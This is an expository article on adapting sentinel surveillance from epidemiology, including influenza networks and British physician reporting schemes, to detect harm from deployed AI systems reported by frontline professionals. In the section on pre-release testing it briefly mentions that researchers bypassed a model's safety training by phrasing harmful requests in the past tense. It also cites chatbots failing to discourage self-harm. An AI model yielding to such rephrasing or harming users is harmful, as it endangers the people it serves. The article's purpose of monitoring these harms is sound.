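# Sentinel surveillance as a model for detecting harmful AI behaviour through frontline professionals

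## What sentinel surveillance is and who first sees harm from AI

Sentinel surveillance tracks a disease through a small number of chosen clinics, hospitals or laboratories that report it carefully, instead of trying to count every case in a country. Networks of family doctors who report influenza are a familiar example. The method may also suit artificial intelligence (AI), because the people who first see an AI system do harm are often professionals doing their ordinary work, such as a psychiatrist whose patient has spent weeks confiding in a chatbot, or a judge who finds an invented precedent in a brief. Harmful AI behaviour here means an output or action of a deployed system that injures someone or clearly goes against its user's instructions or interests. Collecting reports of such behaviour is much easier than estimating the total harm from them, a problem epidemiologists have long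 worked on for disease.

### Passive, active and sentinel systems

*Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) manual by German, Lee and colleagues, defines surveillance as the continuing, systematic collection and analysis of data about a health event, and the sharing of those data with people who can act on them. WHO's *How to conduct effective vaccine-preventable diseases case-based surveillance* (2017), a training module for immunisation programme managers, describes three ways to collect the data.

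In passive surveillance, every institution that sees patients sends in a routine report, usually monthly, and nobody goes looking for cases. This is cheap and covers a whole country, but it depends on many busy people, and the reports are rarely complete or on time. In active surveillance, staff visit clinics, read the registers and question health workers. This is expensive, so health authorities keep it mainly for diseases they hope to eliminate, where every case matters. A sentinel system takes reports only from selected sites that are likely to see the disease and have good laboratories and experienced staff.

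Organisers of sentinel surveillance give up a complete count of cases in return for detailed, reliable data on individual patients, which they get quickly and at lower cost, though staffing can still be expensive. According to WHO, sentinel data do not represent the whole country, cannot yield incidence rates (new cases per head of population), and may miss diseases that are rare or that occur outside the areas the sites serve. Some influenza networks can still estimate incidence because they know how many people their sites look after. *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006), edited by Jamison, Breman and colleagues, adds that sentinel sites can miss the early emergence of a new disease, since the first cases may appear anywhere. This is an occasional concern for influenza but a constant one for AI, because new systems keep bringing new kinds of failure.

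Spontaneous reporting is looser than any of these. It has no fixed sites, and anyone who suspects a harm may report it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI that is largely of this type, since it relies on companies and users to send reports in. When no reports arrive, it is hard to tell whether there were no cases or people stopped reporting. Sentinel sites avoid this problem by filing a nil return, a report of zero cases, when they have seen nothing.

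### The terms, with one disease to illustrate them

Legionnaires' disease illustrates most of the technical terms. People catch this pneumonia by inhaling water droplets containing *Legionella* bacteria. Belgium monitors it through compulsory notification by doctors, a voluntary network of sentinel laboratories and a national reference centre. Fastl, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2020), in *The burden of legionnaires’ disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017*, combined the three sources and tried to work out what those sources missed.

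A case definition is a set of written criteria for deciding whether an event counts as a case. The European Union's definition of Legionnaires' disease requires pneumonia, so it excludes a mild, flu-like illness caused by the same bacteria. The Belgian sentinel laboratories, however, report every positive test, whatever the symptoms.

The exposure denominator is the number of people, uses or miles in which the harm could have occurred. Dividing the number of cases by it gives a rate. For example, Belgium's 280 reported cases in 2017 amount to 2.47 per 100,000 inhabitants.

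Coverage is the share of the exposed population that the reporting sites would see. Belgium's sentinel laboratories carry out around half of the country's diagnostic tests.

Reporting completeness is the share of true cases that end up in the records. Fastl and colleagues estimated that 2,674 people in Belgium had the disease in 2017, so the 280 reports captured about one case in ten. The term is not always used this way, which can mislead readers. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) applies it only to patients who have sought medical care, which gives a much higher figure. An estimate of 65% for doctors' notifications in the Belgian region of Wallonia uses this narrower definition, so it is compatible with the estimate of one in ten.

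Selection bias arises when the people or events observed differ systematically from the rest. When a new strain of influenza appeared in Mexico in 2009, people with severe symptoms were the most likely to be diagnosed. *Use of Cumulative Incidence of Novel Influenza A/H1N1 in Foreign Travelers* explains that the early figures therefore made the disease look rarer and more dangerous than it was.

Recognition bias arises when observers differ, or change over time, in how readily they notice a case. Belgium's reported cases of Legionnaires' disease rose from 191 in 2015 to 280 in 2017, perhaps because doctors had become more aware of the disease and because health insurance began paying for a urine test in hospitals in September 2016. Fastl and colleagues also mention climate change and an ageing population, but their counts cannot show which explanation is right.

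### How a harm becomes a report

A case has to pass through several stages before anyone counts it. German and colleagues list them for disease: the event occurs, it comes to the attention of an institution that reports, someone there identifies it, and someone passes it on. For AI it helps to put exposure at the front:

reports = people exposed × harm rate × share seen by a frontline professional × share recognised × share reported

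Each share applies only to the cases left after the previous step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people use a chatbot and it harms 1 in 1,000 of them, or 100 people. One in five of these, 20 people, sees a professional at a reporting site. The professionals recognise the chatbot's role in half of the 20 cases and report 30% of the 10 they recognise, which results in three reports.

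Then a newspaper story makes the professionals more alert, and they recognise all 20. They send six reports, although the chatbot has harmed the same number of people as before. They would also have sent six if the harm rate had doubled instead, or if twice as many people had used the chatbot and the harm rate had stayed the same.

| | Starting point | Recognition doubles | Harm rate doubles | Use doubles |
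|---|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| People harmed | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Seen by a professional | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Recognised | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reported | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Someone who received only the bottom row could not tell the last three columns apart.

Epidemiologists also work backwards from the number of reports to estimate how many people were harmed. At the starting point, 3% of harmed people give rise to a report (20% × 50% × 30%), so each report represents about 33 people. Gibbons and colleagues call this inverse a multiplication factor. In their example, 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms seek care, and 55% of those who seek care enter the records, so 1,000 reported cases imply roughly 3,300 infections. The factor is accurate only if the percentages used to calculate it are accurate. After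 the newspaper story, each report represents about 17 people, so an analyst who kept multiplying by 33 would estimate 200 victims when there were 100.

The same paper separates cases lost because the person never sought care from cases lost after the person did. Training professionals can reduce only the second kind of loss. In the invented example, 80 of the 100 harmed people never meet a professional at a reporting site, so even perfect recognition and diligence would produce only 20 reports.

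Reed, Angulo and colleagues (2009), in *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009*, estimated the share of cases that passed each step from illness to official report. Among people who did not need hospital treatment, they estimated that 42–58% sought care, 19–34% of those gave a specimen, and 20–30% of specimens went for confirmatory testing. Losses in the laboratory and in final reporting were small. Each reported case therefore represented about 33 people with the illness. By 12 May, health authorities had told doctors to concentrate confirmatory testing on hospital patients, so Reed and colleagues lowered their estimate of the share of specimens sent for testing to 5–15%. This raised the number of people represented by each reported case to 84. Unadjusted case counts would have made the change in testing policy look like a change in the epidemic.

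Selection can also greatly distort estimates of severity. Of the 43,677 confirmed cases, 5,009 were hospital patients, or about 11%. The estimated share fell to 0.45% once the model accounted for mild cases that nobody had tested. Staff in a psychiatric ward or an emergency department would likewise see a sample of harm from AI that is skewed toward severe cases.

German and colleagues point out that a surveillance system that misses many cases can still track a trend, as long as its sensitivity stays reasonably constant. Heightened awareness is one of the things they say can change that sensitivity. Sensitivity is hard to keep constant in AI monitoring. Public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on news reports, and Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that the raw counts mix people's readiness to report, the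 scale of use and the harm per use. They propose that analysts first specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period.

One of their own examples shows why. They asked how many conversations per year involve an AI system encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users who have come to it for support. The public AI Incident Database held two fully matching entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 it held twelve, with an assessed total between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the twelve concerned individual people and three described safety tests. The large total comes from the other three, which are composite entries. One of these was based on a statement about user numbers by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The rise from two to at least ten thousand is mainly due to a change in what an entry contains.

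### Those who deploy AI and those who see its results

Frontline professionals are people whose ordinary work brings them into contact with an AI system's behaviour or with someone it has harmed. Some are deployers, who use the AI under their own authority but did not build it. Deployers include a hospital that buys an AI scribe (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note) and an engineer who gives a task to a coding agent (a program that writes and runs code with little supervision). Other professionals meet people whom an AI system has harmed somewhere else. For example, a psychiatrist who admits a patient with delusions about a chatbot did not choose the chatbot or watch the patient use it. One person can belong to both groups, since the same psychiatrist may dictate notes to an AI scribe.

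Organisations that deploy AI know who was exposed to it. A hospital using an AI scribe can count the consultations in which the scribe ran and identify the patients involved. It is less able to see the outcome, because an error in a note may cause harm months later in another clinic. A psychiatrist can examine a patient's illness in detail, but cannot say how many people in the district use chatbots without falling ill, and may never see this patient's chatbot conversations. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that when AI health guidance causes harm, no record of it exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it.

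National surveys could give the psychiatrist a rough denominator. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, use a survey of 1,163 US adults, 57% of whom used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. But 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree, so a clinic that applied the national average to its own neighbourhood could be badly wrong. Platforms' logs do not solve the problem either, because they cover only active users. Parikh and colleagues compare them to a study of smoking that draws its data only from people who buy cigarettes.

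Patients can also be exposed to AI in ways they cannot report. Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on air pollution between personal exposure, where someone chooses to use an AI tool, and ambient exposure, which reaches people through institutions whether they use AI or not. A patient whose doctor relies on a diagnostic algorithm has ambient exposure and may not know it. A psychiatrist could detect personal exposure by asking "do you use a chatbot?", but would need the deployer's records to detect ambient exposure.

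The hospital also has a reason to stay silent that the psychiatrist lacks, because reporting a harmful error by its scribe means reporting on its own purchase, and perhaps on its own negligence. So far, the law has concentrated on the organisations that make or run AI systems. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires both providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but only providers must do so for the most powerful general-purpose models. Laws in California and, from 2027, New York apply to only a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and incidents in which a developer loses control of a system. None of these laws requires a report from a doctor who simply treats the injured person.

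### Why testing before release is not enough

Sentinel surveillance is needed because developers probably cannot find every harmful behaviour before release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two reasons: performance on standard tests does not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and the possible uses are too varied for anyone to write a test for every failure. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Testers can also miss rare harms. If a product harms 1 in 1,000 people, a tester who watched 1,000 people use it would have a 37% chance of seeing no harm. Harms that develop slowly are probably even harder to find, because most experiments on AI's effects involve a single task over a short period. Parikh and colleagues liken this to studying diet by measuring one meal. Developers also update their models,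 so the system that harms someone in the autumn may differ from the one that researchers examined in the spring.

Monitoring AI systems in use therefore has to catch harms that nobody predicted. Sentinel surveillance is at a disadvantage here because its sites need a case definition before they can start. Bommasani and colleagues favour open reporting partly because it doesn't require regulators to list harms in advance, though they concede that the criteria must still be narrow enough to be usable. Open reporting is better for discovering a new kind of harm, which sentinel sites are better placed to measure once someone has described it.

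Among the public-health systems, influenza networks show how to choose sites and estimate what share of the population they see. British physician schemes show how to find out what reporters miss, and HIV testing in antenatal clinics shows how to correct a sample known to be skewed. Hospitals and software engineers deploy AI systems, and driverless-car companies run their own, so their records can help estimate how often harm occurs per consultation, task or mile. Courts and psychiatric services, including the Danish ones whose records researchers have searched, see outcomes, so they can show what the harm looks like and whom it affects, but not how common it is among users. AI developers can count conversations on a scale no clinic could match, but they generally can't see what happens to the person after the conversation ends.

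## Influenza networks: choosing sites and estimating what they cover

When a new influenza virus spread around the world in 2009, most countries had no routine surveillance of severe influenza, so they struggled to compare the pandemic with earlier seasons. The World Health Organization (WHO) later published common rules for sentinel networks in its *Global Epidemiological Surveillance Standards for Influenza* (2013). WHO asks countries to monitor clinic patients with a cough and a fever of at least 38°C that began in the last ten days, and patients admitted to hospital with similar symptoms. Many other infections cause these symptoms, so laboratories test some or all of the patients for influenza.

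### What makes a good site

A site first needs the capacity to take part for years, which requires willing managers and staff, reliable specimen storage and shipping, a way to send in data, and stable funding. Its patients should also resemble the population under surveillance in age and income. WHO therefore prefers a general clinic to a diabetes clinic, and a community hospital to a specialist centre that takes difficult cases from elsewhere. Where no single site is representative, several can balance one another, for example by covering both urban and rural areas or different climates.

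To calculate rates, a site also needs a denominator. For a hospital, this is its catchment population, the people who would normally go there if they fell ill. WHO suggests estimating it by surveying local residents about where they seek care, or by using other hospitals' admission records to work out what share of the area's respiratory patients the site receives. Suppose a district has 200,000 inhabitants and the sentinel hospital admits 40% of the district's respiratory patients. Its catchment population is then about 80,000, and 120 influenza admissions a year give a rate of 150 per 100,000, compared with 60 if the whole district were used as the denominator.

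If nobody can estimate the catchment, the site can report influenza as a share of all its admissions or visits, as the US network of outpatient clinics does. This share is useful for tracking a season, but it would also rise if patients with other complaints stayed at home.

WHO gives no ideal number of sites. It advises countries to start with one or a few and to add more only when those work well, because a small amount of good data is more useful than a large amount of poor data. Adding sites also costs money, and it reduces only random error, not errors that all the sites share. If every clinic tests only the patients who look most ill, results from a thousand clinics will be as biased as results from ten, but they will look more precise.

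Even a good site can produce a biased sample. Doctors who choose whom to test tend to pick small children, the elderly and people with chronic illnesses. Testing the first two patients of the day can also bias the sample, since different people come at different hours. WHO recommends a fixed rule that takes the choice away from the doctor, such as testing every fifth patient who meets the case definition.

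### How Indonesia chose six hospitals out of 2,165

At the end of 2012, Indonesia's health ministry closed two hospital surveillance systems, both of which had sites that reported very little. *Application of WHO’s guideline for the selection of sentinel sites* (Susilarini, Sitorus and colleagues, 2014) describes how the ministry chose hospitals for the system that replaced them.

The country had 2,165 hospitals, too many to inspect. The team considered only the 50 public hospitals that had taken part in the old systems, and ranked them by how many of their monthly reports had arrived and how many had arrived on time. Twenty passed a threshold of 50%. The team grouped these into five regions, intending to keep at most the two best performers in each, and ended up with eight hospitals to visit.

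Each visit took four to six hours. The inspectors worked through 21 questions about staff, refrigerators, internet access, couriers, patients' ages and incomes, and whether the hospital recorded home addresses, which they could later use to estimate its catchment. They also calculated that a site would cost about $40,000 a year and that the available money would support six sites for three years. Managers at two of the eight hospitals, in South and West Kalimantan, were unwilling to take part. The team excluded both, reasoning that it could solve most other problems if a hospital wanted to cooperate, and the remaining six became the network.

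The selection process produced hospitals that were likely to report, but it excluded about 98% of Indonesia's hospitals, including every private one, before anyone considered whom they treated. Only one candidate in the south and one in the east passed the performance threshold, so there was no choice of site in those regions. Of the eight hospitals visited, four were on Java or Kalimantan, despite the intended limit of two per region. Hospitals that report on time may also have better staff or serve better-connected towns, although two of the six chosen said that most of their patients had low incomes.

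Susilarini and colleagues accept that only later studies can show whether the six sites represent the country. The compromise seems reasonable for the network's main purpose, which is to follow influenza trends in different parts of Indonesia, but it would be a weak basis for estimating a national total.

### Choosing sites by algorithm

Iowa's sentinel doctors were volunteers, so nobody had planned their locations. In *Optimizing influenza sentinel surveillance at the state level*, Polgreen, Chen and colleagues (2009) calculated how many more people a planned network could reach. They counted a resident as covered if a site lay within 20 miles, and used a maximal coverage model to look for the set of sites that covered the most residents.

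There are more than a trillion trillion ways to choose 22 sites from the 143 candidates, so no computer can check them all. Fairchild, Polgreen and colleagues explain the usual shortcut, a greedy algorithm, in *How many suffice?* (2013). It starts with the site that covers the most people, then adds the site that covers the most people not yet covered, and so on. The resulting set always covers at least 63% (1 − 1/e) as many people as the best possible set.

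In Iowa, the first site covered 15% of the population and the second raised this to 25%, after which the gains shrank. Ten planned sites covered 56% of Iowans, the same share as the 22 existing sites. With 22 planned sites, coverage rose above 75%, nearly 600,000 more people than the existing sites covered.

People who live within 20 miles of a clinic may not go there when they are ill. Fairchild and colleagues came closer to measuring who would. They used two million billing records from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, to model which patients would go to which site. Iowa's 19 existing sites would have seen about 24% of the cases, compared with 28.5% for 19 sites chosen by the maximal coverage model and an average of about 14% for 19 random sites.

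Following the timing of an epidemic took far fewer sites. Weekly counts from two well-placed sites had a correlation of 0.9 with the full record, compared with 0.98 for the existing 19 sites. An organiser who only wants to know when a problem is growing can therefore use a much smaller network than one who wants to catch a large share of the cases.

Scarpino, Dimitrov and Meyers (2012), in *Optimizing Provider Recruitment for Influenza Surveillance Networks*, doubted that reaching the most people was the right goal. Their example was Texas, which had 205 volunteer providers in the 2009–2010 season, only about half of them reporting in most weeks. The state recruited mainly in cities of at least 100,000 people. But influenza rises and falls at much the same time in San Antonio, Austin and Dallas, so reports from one of these cities already reveal much about the other two, and recruiting another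 doctor there adds little information even though it adds many people to the network.

They therefore scored each possible network by how well its weekly reports predicted hospital admissions for influenza and similar illness across Texas:

score = 1 − (variation in admissions that the reports leave unexplained ÷ total variation in admissions)

A score of 1 means that the reports predict admissions perfectly, and 0 means that they are no help. To build a network, Scarpino and colleagues created one hypothetical provider for each ZIP code and gave each the missed weeks and errors of a real Texas provider. They simulated the providers' reports, added the provider that raised the score most, and repeated the step until the network was full. Choosing providers one at a time keeps the score from falling far below the best possible because the score is submodular, meaning that a provider adds less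 to a large network than to a small one.

The resulting network tracked admissions more closely than the state's 2008 network or a maximal coverage network of the same size. It could also outperform the state's network with far fewer providers. Only two of its first ten sites were in the major population centres. When Scarpino and colleagues designed networks with data from 2001 to 2007 and tested them on data from 2008, their method again did best at almost every network size.

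Reports from real doctors might fit less well than the simulated ones, which were derived from local hospital records, because the network had to predict the statewide total of such records. The method also requires years of past data on the outcome, whereas maximal coverage needs only a population map. Most harms from AI have no such data, so the first networks would probably have to choose sites based on the people they reach.

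A network can also predict a state's total well but track its poorest residents badly. *Socioeconomic bias in influenza surveillance* (2020) found that US surveillance data represented better-off groups much more fully than the communities most at risk. It also found that the US sentinel network was weakest in the poorest quarter of ZIP codes, and that adding newer electronic sources, including Google's estimates from web searches, did not fix this.

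### From volunteers' reports to a national estimate

Both algorithms assume that the chosen doctor will agree to take part. *Improving incidence estimation in practice-based sentinel surveillance networks* (Souty and Boëlle, 2016) reports that only a few percent of general practitioners (GPs) in France do, and that most leave after a couple of years. Organisers often have to accept the volunteers they get and correct for their uneven distribution afterwards.

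Invented numbers can illustrate the correction. A country has an urban and a rural region, each with one million people. The urban volunteers look after 100,000 people and see 300 cases of influenza, while the rural volunteers look after 20,000 and see 20 cases.

| | Population | People covered | Cases seen | Each case stands for | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
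| Rural | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Weighted total | 2,000,000 | 120,000 | 320 | | 4,000 |
| Pooled total | 2,000,000 | 120,000 | 320 | 16.7 | about 5,300 |

Pooling overestimates the total by a third because five-sixths of the people under observation live in the urban region, where influenza is three times as common, but only half the country lives there. Weighting corrects this by counting each region in proportion to its population. However, the rural estimate depends on very few patients, so one more rural case adds 50 to the estimated national total, compared with 10 for one more urban case. Weighting also assumes that the volunteers' patients are typical of their region. If the rural volunteers all work in one unusually healthy valley, the weighted estimate will be too low.

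France's Sentinelles network, which began in 1984, applies this method with a substitute for the people covered. French patients may consult any GP, so no doctor has a fixed list of patients to use as a denominator. The network uses the share of doctors instead:

estimated cases in a region = cases reported × (all GPs in the region ÷ sentinel GPs in the region)

The national estimate is the sum of the regional estimates. The weights differ between regions because the network included 0.3% of GPs in Picardy and 7.1% in Corsica in 2015, according to *Improving regional influenza surveillance through a combination of automated outbreak detection methods*. One reported case in Picardy therefore counted as about 330 cases, and one in Corsica as about 14.

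This formula is accurate only if sentinel doctors see as many cases as their colleagues in the same region. *Improving disease incidence estimates in primary care surveillance systems* (Souty, Turbelin and colleagues, 2014) checked this using the national health insurer's records of almost every consultation in France. The 442 volunteer sentinel doctors were similar in age to other GPs, but 47% of them practised in the southeast, compared with 27% of all French GPs. They also saw slightly more patients per week (94 versus 92), mainly because they saw more children. Sentinel doctors reported more cases each in regions where they held more consultations.

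Souty and colleagues then replaced the share of doctors with the share of consultations, calculated separately for each region, week and age group. The national estimates fell by only 3% to 11%, depending on the disease, and the network still detected epidemics in the same seasons. The estimates for individual regions changed more, by up to 40% downwards or 55% upwards. Errors in different regions had largely cancelled out in the national total, so a network can be fairly accurate for a country even if its estimates for single regions are misleading.

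Nobody knew the true number of cases, so Souty and colleagues could not show directly that the new figures were better. They found instead that regional estimates became more alike and that influenza in neighbouring regions followed a more similar course, as one would expect when people commute between them. This is encouraging, but a direct test would need an independent population survey, like those used to check HIV figures from antenatal clinics. *Pertussis surveillance results from a French general practitioner network*, which covers 2017 to 2020, still describes the network's weighting as only a partial correction.

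Souty and Boëlle later found another source of error, the number of competing doctors nearby. Where GPs are scarce, each sees more patients with acute illnesses. During a typical epidemic, a sentinel doctor in a district with 75 GPs per 100,000 people reported 42 cases of influenza-like illness, compared with 34 in a district with 125. To see how this affects different ways of choosing sites, they simulated epidemics across France and estimated the epidemics' size from several imaginary networks, using the weights based on numbers of doctors.

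| Imaginary network | Error in estimated incidence |
|---|---|
| 300 GPs at random (average) | +4% |
| One GP in each département's administrative centre | −24% |
| GPs where doctors are most plentiful | −37% |
| GPs where doctors are scarcest | +164% |
| 300 GPs chosen for maximal coverage | +33% |
| Locations of the real Sentinelles GPs | +10% |

The maximal coverage network had 79% of the French population within its reach but overestimated influenza by a third. Its sites tended to be in places with slightly fewer doctors than average, where each doctor sees more cases, and the formula multiplied those higher counts by the number of doctors in the region. A network with high coverage can still be biased if its sites differ from the rest in a way that affects the count.

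The simulation probably exaggerates these errors. It assumed that cases per doctor are inversely proportional to the density of doctors, so going from 75 to 125 GPs per 100,000 people would cut cases per doctor by 40%. In the real reports, the drop was only about 19%. Adjusting for the density of doctors brought the estimates from every simulated network closer to the true values. When Souty and Boëlle applied such adjustments to the real network, its estimates fell by 1.6% to 9.9%.

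### Sites for measuring and sites for early warning

Sentinel sites are weaker at finding something new, and WHO does not intend its standards for that purpose. Early detection requires someone to notice and report an unusual event while it still involves only a few people in one place. The first US cases of the 2009 pandemic illustrate this difference.

CDC's *Swine Influenza A (H1N1) Infection in Two Children* (2009) describes a ten-year-old boy in San Diego County and a nine-year-old girl in neighbouring Imperial County who both fell ill at the end of March. The boy's clinic swabbed him for a clinical study of a new diagnostic device, which detected influenza A but none of the human subtypes it could recognise. Reference laboratories could not classify the virus either. The girl went to a clinic that was taking part in an influenza surveillance project, and CDC received her sample after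 it too was found to contain an influenza A virus that nobody could classify. By 17 April CDC had found that both children had the same new swine influenza virus. Ordinary surveillance data from the two counties, and from California as a whole, showed influenza declining at the time.

According to *Department of Defense influenza and other respiratory disease surveillance*, the device trial was at the Naval Medical Center in San Diego, and the girl's clinic was part of a collaboration with CDC's Border Infectious Disease Surveillance project. The San Diego broadcaster KPBS described the border project as a network of about a dozen hospitals and clinics between San Diego and Texas. Its California part was small. *Influenza-like illness surveillance on the California-Mexico border, 2004-2009* (2012) reports samples from 1,855 people over six years, about 300 a year, and describes the area as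 ideal for surveillance because so many people cross the border every day.

The device trial found the virus by luck, since nobody had set it up to look for new strains. The border project had chosen its location deliberately, but that may not be why it found the virus. CDC's *Swine Influenza A (H1N1) Infections* (24 April 2009) reports that none of the US patients then known had visited Mexico in the week before falling ill. But in both projects, a laboratory could recognise that a sample fitted no known category, and staff then passed it on to someone who could investigate.

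Routine surveillance found five of the six further cases in the April update. In each, a doctor suspected influenza, took a specimen and had it sent to a public health laboratory in the usual way. All five patients had sought care by 15 April, before CDC's first announcement. Routine surveillance would probably have found the virus soon anyway, so the special projects may have detected it only days or weeks earlier.

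An exposed site is more likely to detect a new strain, but its results overstate how common the strain is nationally. Suppose, for example, that a new strain accounts for 1 in 1,000 influenza-like illnesses nationally but 1 in 100 at a border clinic. If each clinic tests 50 patients, a typical clinic has about a 5% chance of finding the strain and the border clinic has about a 39% chance. But using the border clinic's rate as the national figure would overestimate the strain's share of illnesses tenfold.

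An algorithm that selects sites for how well they predict seasonal influenza could make new strains harder to detect. Scarpino and colleagues warn that their sparse networks may be unsuitable for finding emerging strains, because a new virus may not spread in the same pattern as seasonal ones. They cite a Beijing study in which large hospitals gave the best information on seasonal influenza, while smaller provincial hospitals were more useful for monitoring H5N1 bird flu.

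A country can use both kinds of site if it doesn't pool their results. If statisticians know the border clinic's catchment, they can treat the border as a separate region and weight it by its small population. They could not do this for the device trial because its participants didn't represent any definable population. The trial could show that the virus was present, but not how many people had it.

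## British physician reporting schemes: calibrating the people who report

A sentinel network's figures depend on how reliably the doctors at its sites report what they see. The organisers of two British schemes have studied this for decades. The British Paediatric Surveillance Unit (BPSU) asks paediatricians whether they have seen any of a few rare disorders. The Health and Occupation Research network (THOR) asks doctors to judge whether a patient's work caused an illness. That judgement is closer to the one a professional would have to make when an AI system may have harmed someone.

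### A card that needs an answer every month

The British Paediatric Surveillance Unit (BPSU), founded in 1986, sends consultant paediatricians in the UK and Ireland a monthly card listing up to a dozen disorders under study. The card was originally orange and posted, but is now electronic. Doctors report a case or choose "nothing to report", and researchers then send a questionnaire to each doctor who reported a case. In one study, *Epidemiology of progressive intellectual and neurological deterioration in UK children*, they could also telephone or visit the doctor. This system keeps the monthly task short for the thousands of doctors with no cases to report, and lets researchers remove duplicates and mistaken reports later.

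A case definition can allow doctors to report an illness without judging its cause. For *Surveillance of congenital Zika syndrome in England and Wales*, paediatricians reported babies up to six months old who had an unusually small head, or a neurological abnormality that needed investigation, and whose mothers had travelled to a country with Zika transmission during or shortly before pregnancy.

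In 2006, about 2,400 paediatricians took part and returned more than 90% of cards (Knowles, Smith and colleagues, 2006, *Using multiple sources to improve and measure case ascertainment in surveillance studies*). Annual response rates were still between 88% and 94% from 2016 to 2020.

Nil returns make these rates measurable. Suppose 2,000 doctors receive a card and report 18 cases. If doctors replied only when they had seen a case, the organisers could not tell whether the nearly 2,000 silent doctors had seen any. With nil returns and a 90% response rate, they are uncertain about only 200. If those 200 see cases as often as their colleagues do, they have seen two more, for a total of 20. If they see cases twice as often, the total is 22. With a 53% response rate, the same 18 reports would imply 34 cases under the first assumption and 50 under the second.

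The figure of 53% comes from a study of patients with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that used both the BPSU and a similar scheme for child psychiatrists. *Transition between child and adult services for young people* reports that the average monthly response was 94% among the paediatricians and 53% among the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists also responded less often to the first questionnaire about the patients they had reported (67%, compared with 90%). A monthly card evidently doesn't guarantee a response rate as high as the BPSU's in another profession.

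### Core and sample reporters

THOR began in 1989 with SWORD, a scheme in which chest physicians report lung disease caused by work. It now has similar schemes for dermatologists (EPIDERM), general practitioners, and occupational physicians (OPRA), who look after the health of an organisation's employees. Doctors report new patients whose illness they believe was caused or made worse by work. If they have seen none, they send a nil return.

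At first, every doctor in SWORD reported every month. McDonald, Chen and colleagues (2005), in *Incidence by occupation and industry of acute work related respiratory diseases*, explain that the organisers expected enthusiasm to fade and changed the system in January 1992. They asked 32 chest physicians with a special interest in occupational disease to continue every month as core reporters. They divided the others at random into 12 groups of about 30, and each of these sample reporters now had to report for only one month a year. To estimate the annual total, the organisers multiply the sample reporters' cases by 12:

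estimated cases = core reporters' cases + (12 × sample reporters' cases)

Switching from monthly reporting to one assigned month a year nearly doubled the estimated incidence. Perhaps doctors report more completely when they have to do it only once a year. For example, a doctor who sees two new cases a month but reports only half of them would report 12 a year instead of 24. If the same doctor reports both cases in a single assigned month, multiplying by 12 gives the correct total. But if the doctor also includes a patient from the month before, the estimate rises to 36. The doubling alone cannot show how much of the increase came from more complete reporting and how much from including cases seen outside the assigned month.

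Multiplication also magnifies chance variation. SWORD had 31 core and 308 sample reporters in 2024, according to *The Health and Occupation Research Network* (van Tongeren, 2025). They reported 221 cases, from which THOR estimated a total of 475. These figures imply that about 23 of the reported cases came from sample reporters and account for more than half of the estimate. If such reports vary as random counts usually do, chance alone could move the annual estimate by about 100 cases in either direction.

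Without the sample reporters, however, the scheme would overestimate how many cases chest physicians see. Between 1999 and 2005, core reporters recorded an average of 3.8 cases per card and sample reporters 0.5. If every chest physician in the scheme had been assumed to see as many cases as a core reporter, the total would have been about five times too high.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, reports that about 66% of the eligible chest physicians approached take part, and that about 80% of those respond in their assigned month. THOR's researchers have tried to correct for both the missing doctors and the missing responses. For 2005 to 2007, they estimated that participating doctors accounted for 73% of the cases that chest physicians saw and that 82% of cards came back, so the scheme captured about 60% of cases (0.73 × 0.82). Correcting for the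 missing cases raised the estimated incidence of work-related lung disease from 10 to 17 per 100,000 workers.

HSE's *Work-related ill health statistics based on reports by specialist physicians to THOR* nevertheless leaves the official figures uncorrected. The correction assumes that doctors who do not respond see the same number and type of cases as those who do, and that participants are typical of their specialty. The researchers partly allowed for the large specialist centres, but they could not observe what doctors who did not report had seen.

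### New reporters and tired ones

Doctors tend to report more cases in their first month than later. The excess was 24% among occupational physicians, 31% among chest physicians and 44% among dermatologists who became core reporters. The doctors may have been including patients they had diagnosed before joining. A new network for AI harms would probably receive a similar backlog, and its organisers could mistake the later fall in reports for an improvement in safety.

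Reporters also tire. In THOR's data from 1996 to 2005, the odds that a doctor would fail to return a card rose by 4% to 9% with each year of membership, depending on the group. A false nil return, in which a doctor who has seen a case replies that there is nothing to report, is harder for the organisers to detect than a missing card. *The Health and Occupation Research Network* (Carder, Hussey and colleagues, 2017) suggests that some busy doctors may find this quicker than reporting the case. Among occupational physicians, the odds of a nil return rose by about 6% per year of membership, even after the researchers allowed for the general trend over time.

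The researchers estimate trends with a multilevel model that links each monthly count to the doctor who sent it. The model compares each doctor's later reports with their earlier ones, so the arrival of less interested doctors is not mistaken for a fall in disease. It also adjusts for season and for the excess of reports in the first month.

The researchers tried two further adjustments for fatigue. One added each doctor's years of membership to the model. The other used only data from the first five years of each doctor's membership, before fatigue had much time to build up.

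| Average annual change in reported disease | Before adjusting for fatigue | Adjusted for years of membership | First five years only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disease, dermatologists, 1996–2005 | −2.7% | +2.7% | +3.0% |
| Lung disease, chest physicians, 1999–2005 | +0.3% | +1.5% | −1.1% |
| All work-related illness, occupational physicians, 1996–2005 | +2.6% | +4.4% | +2.8% |
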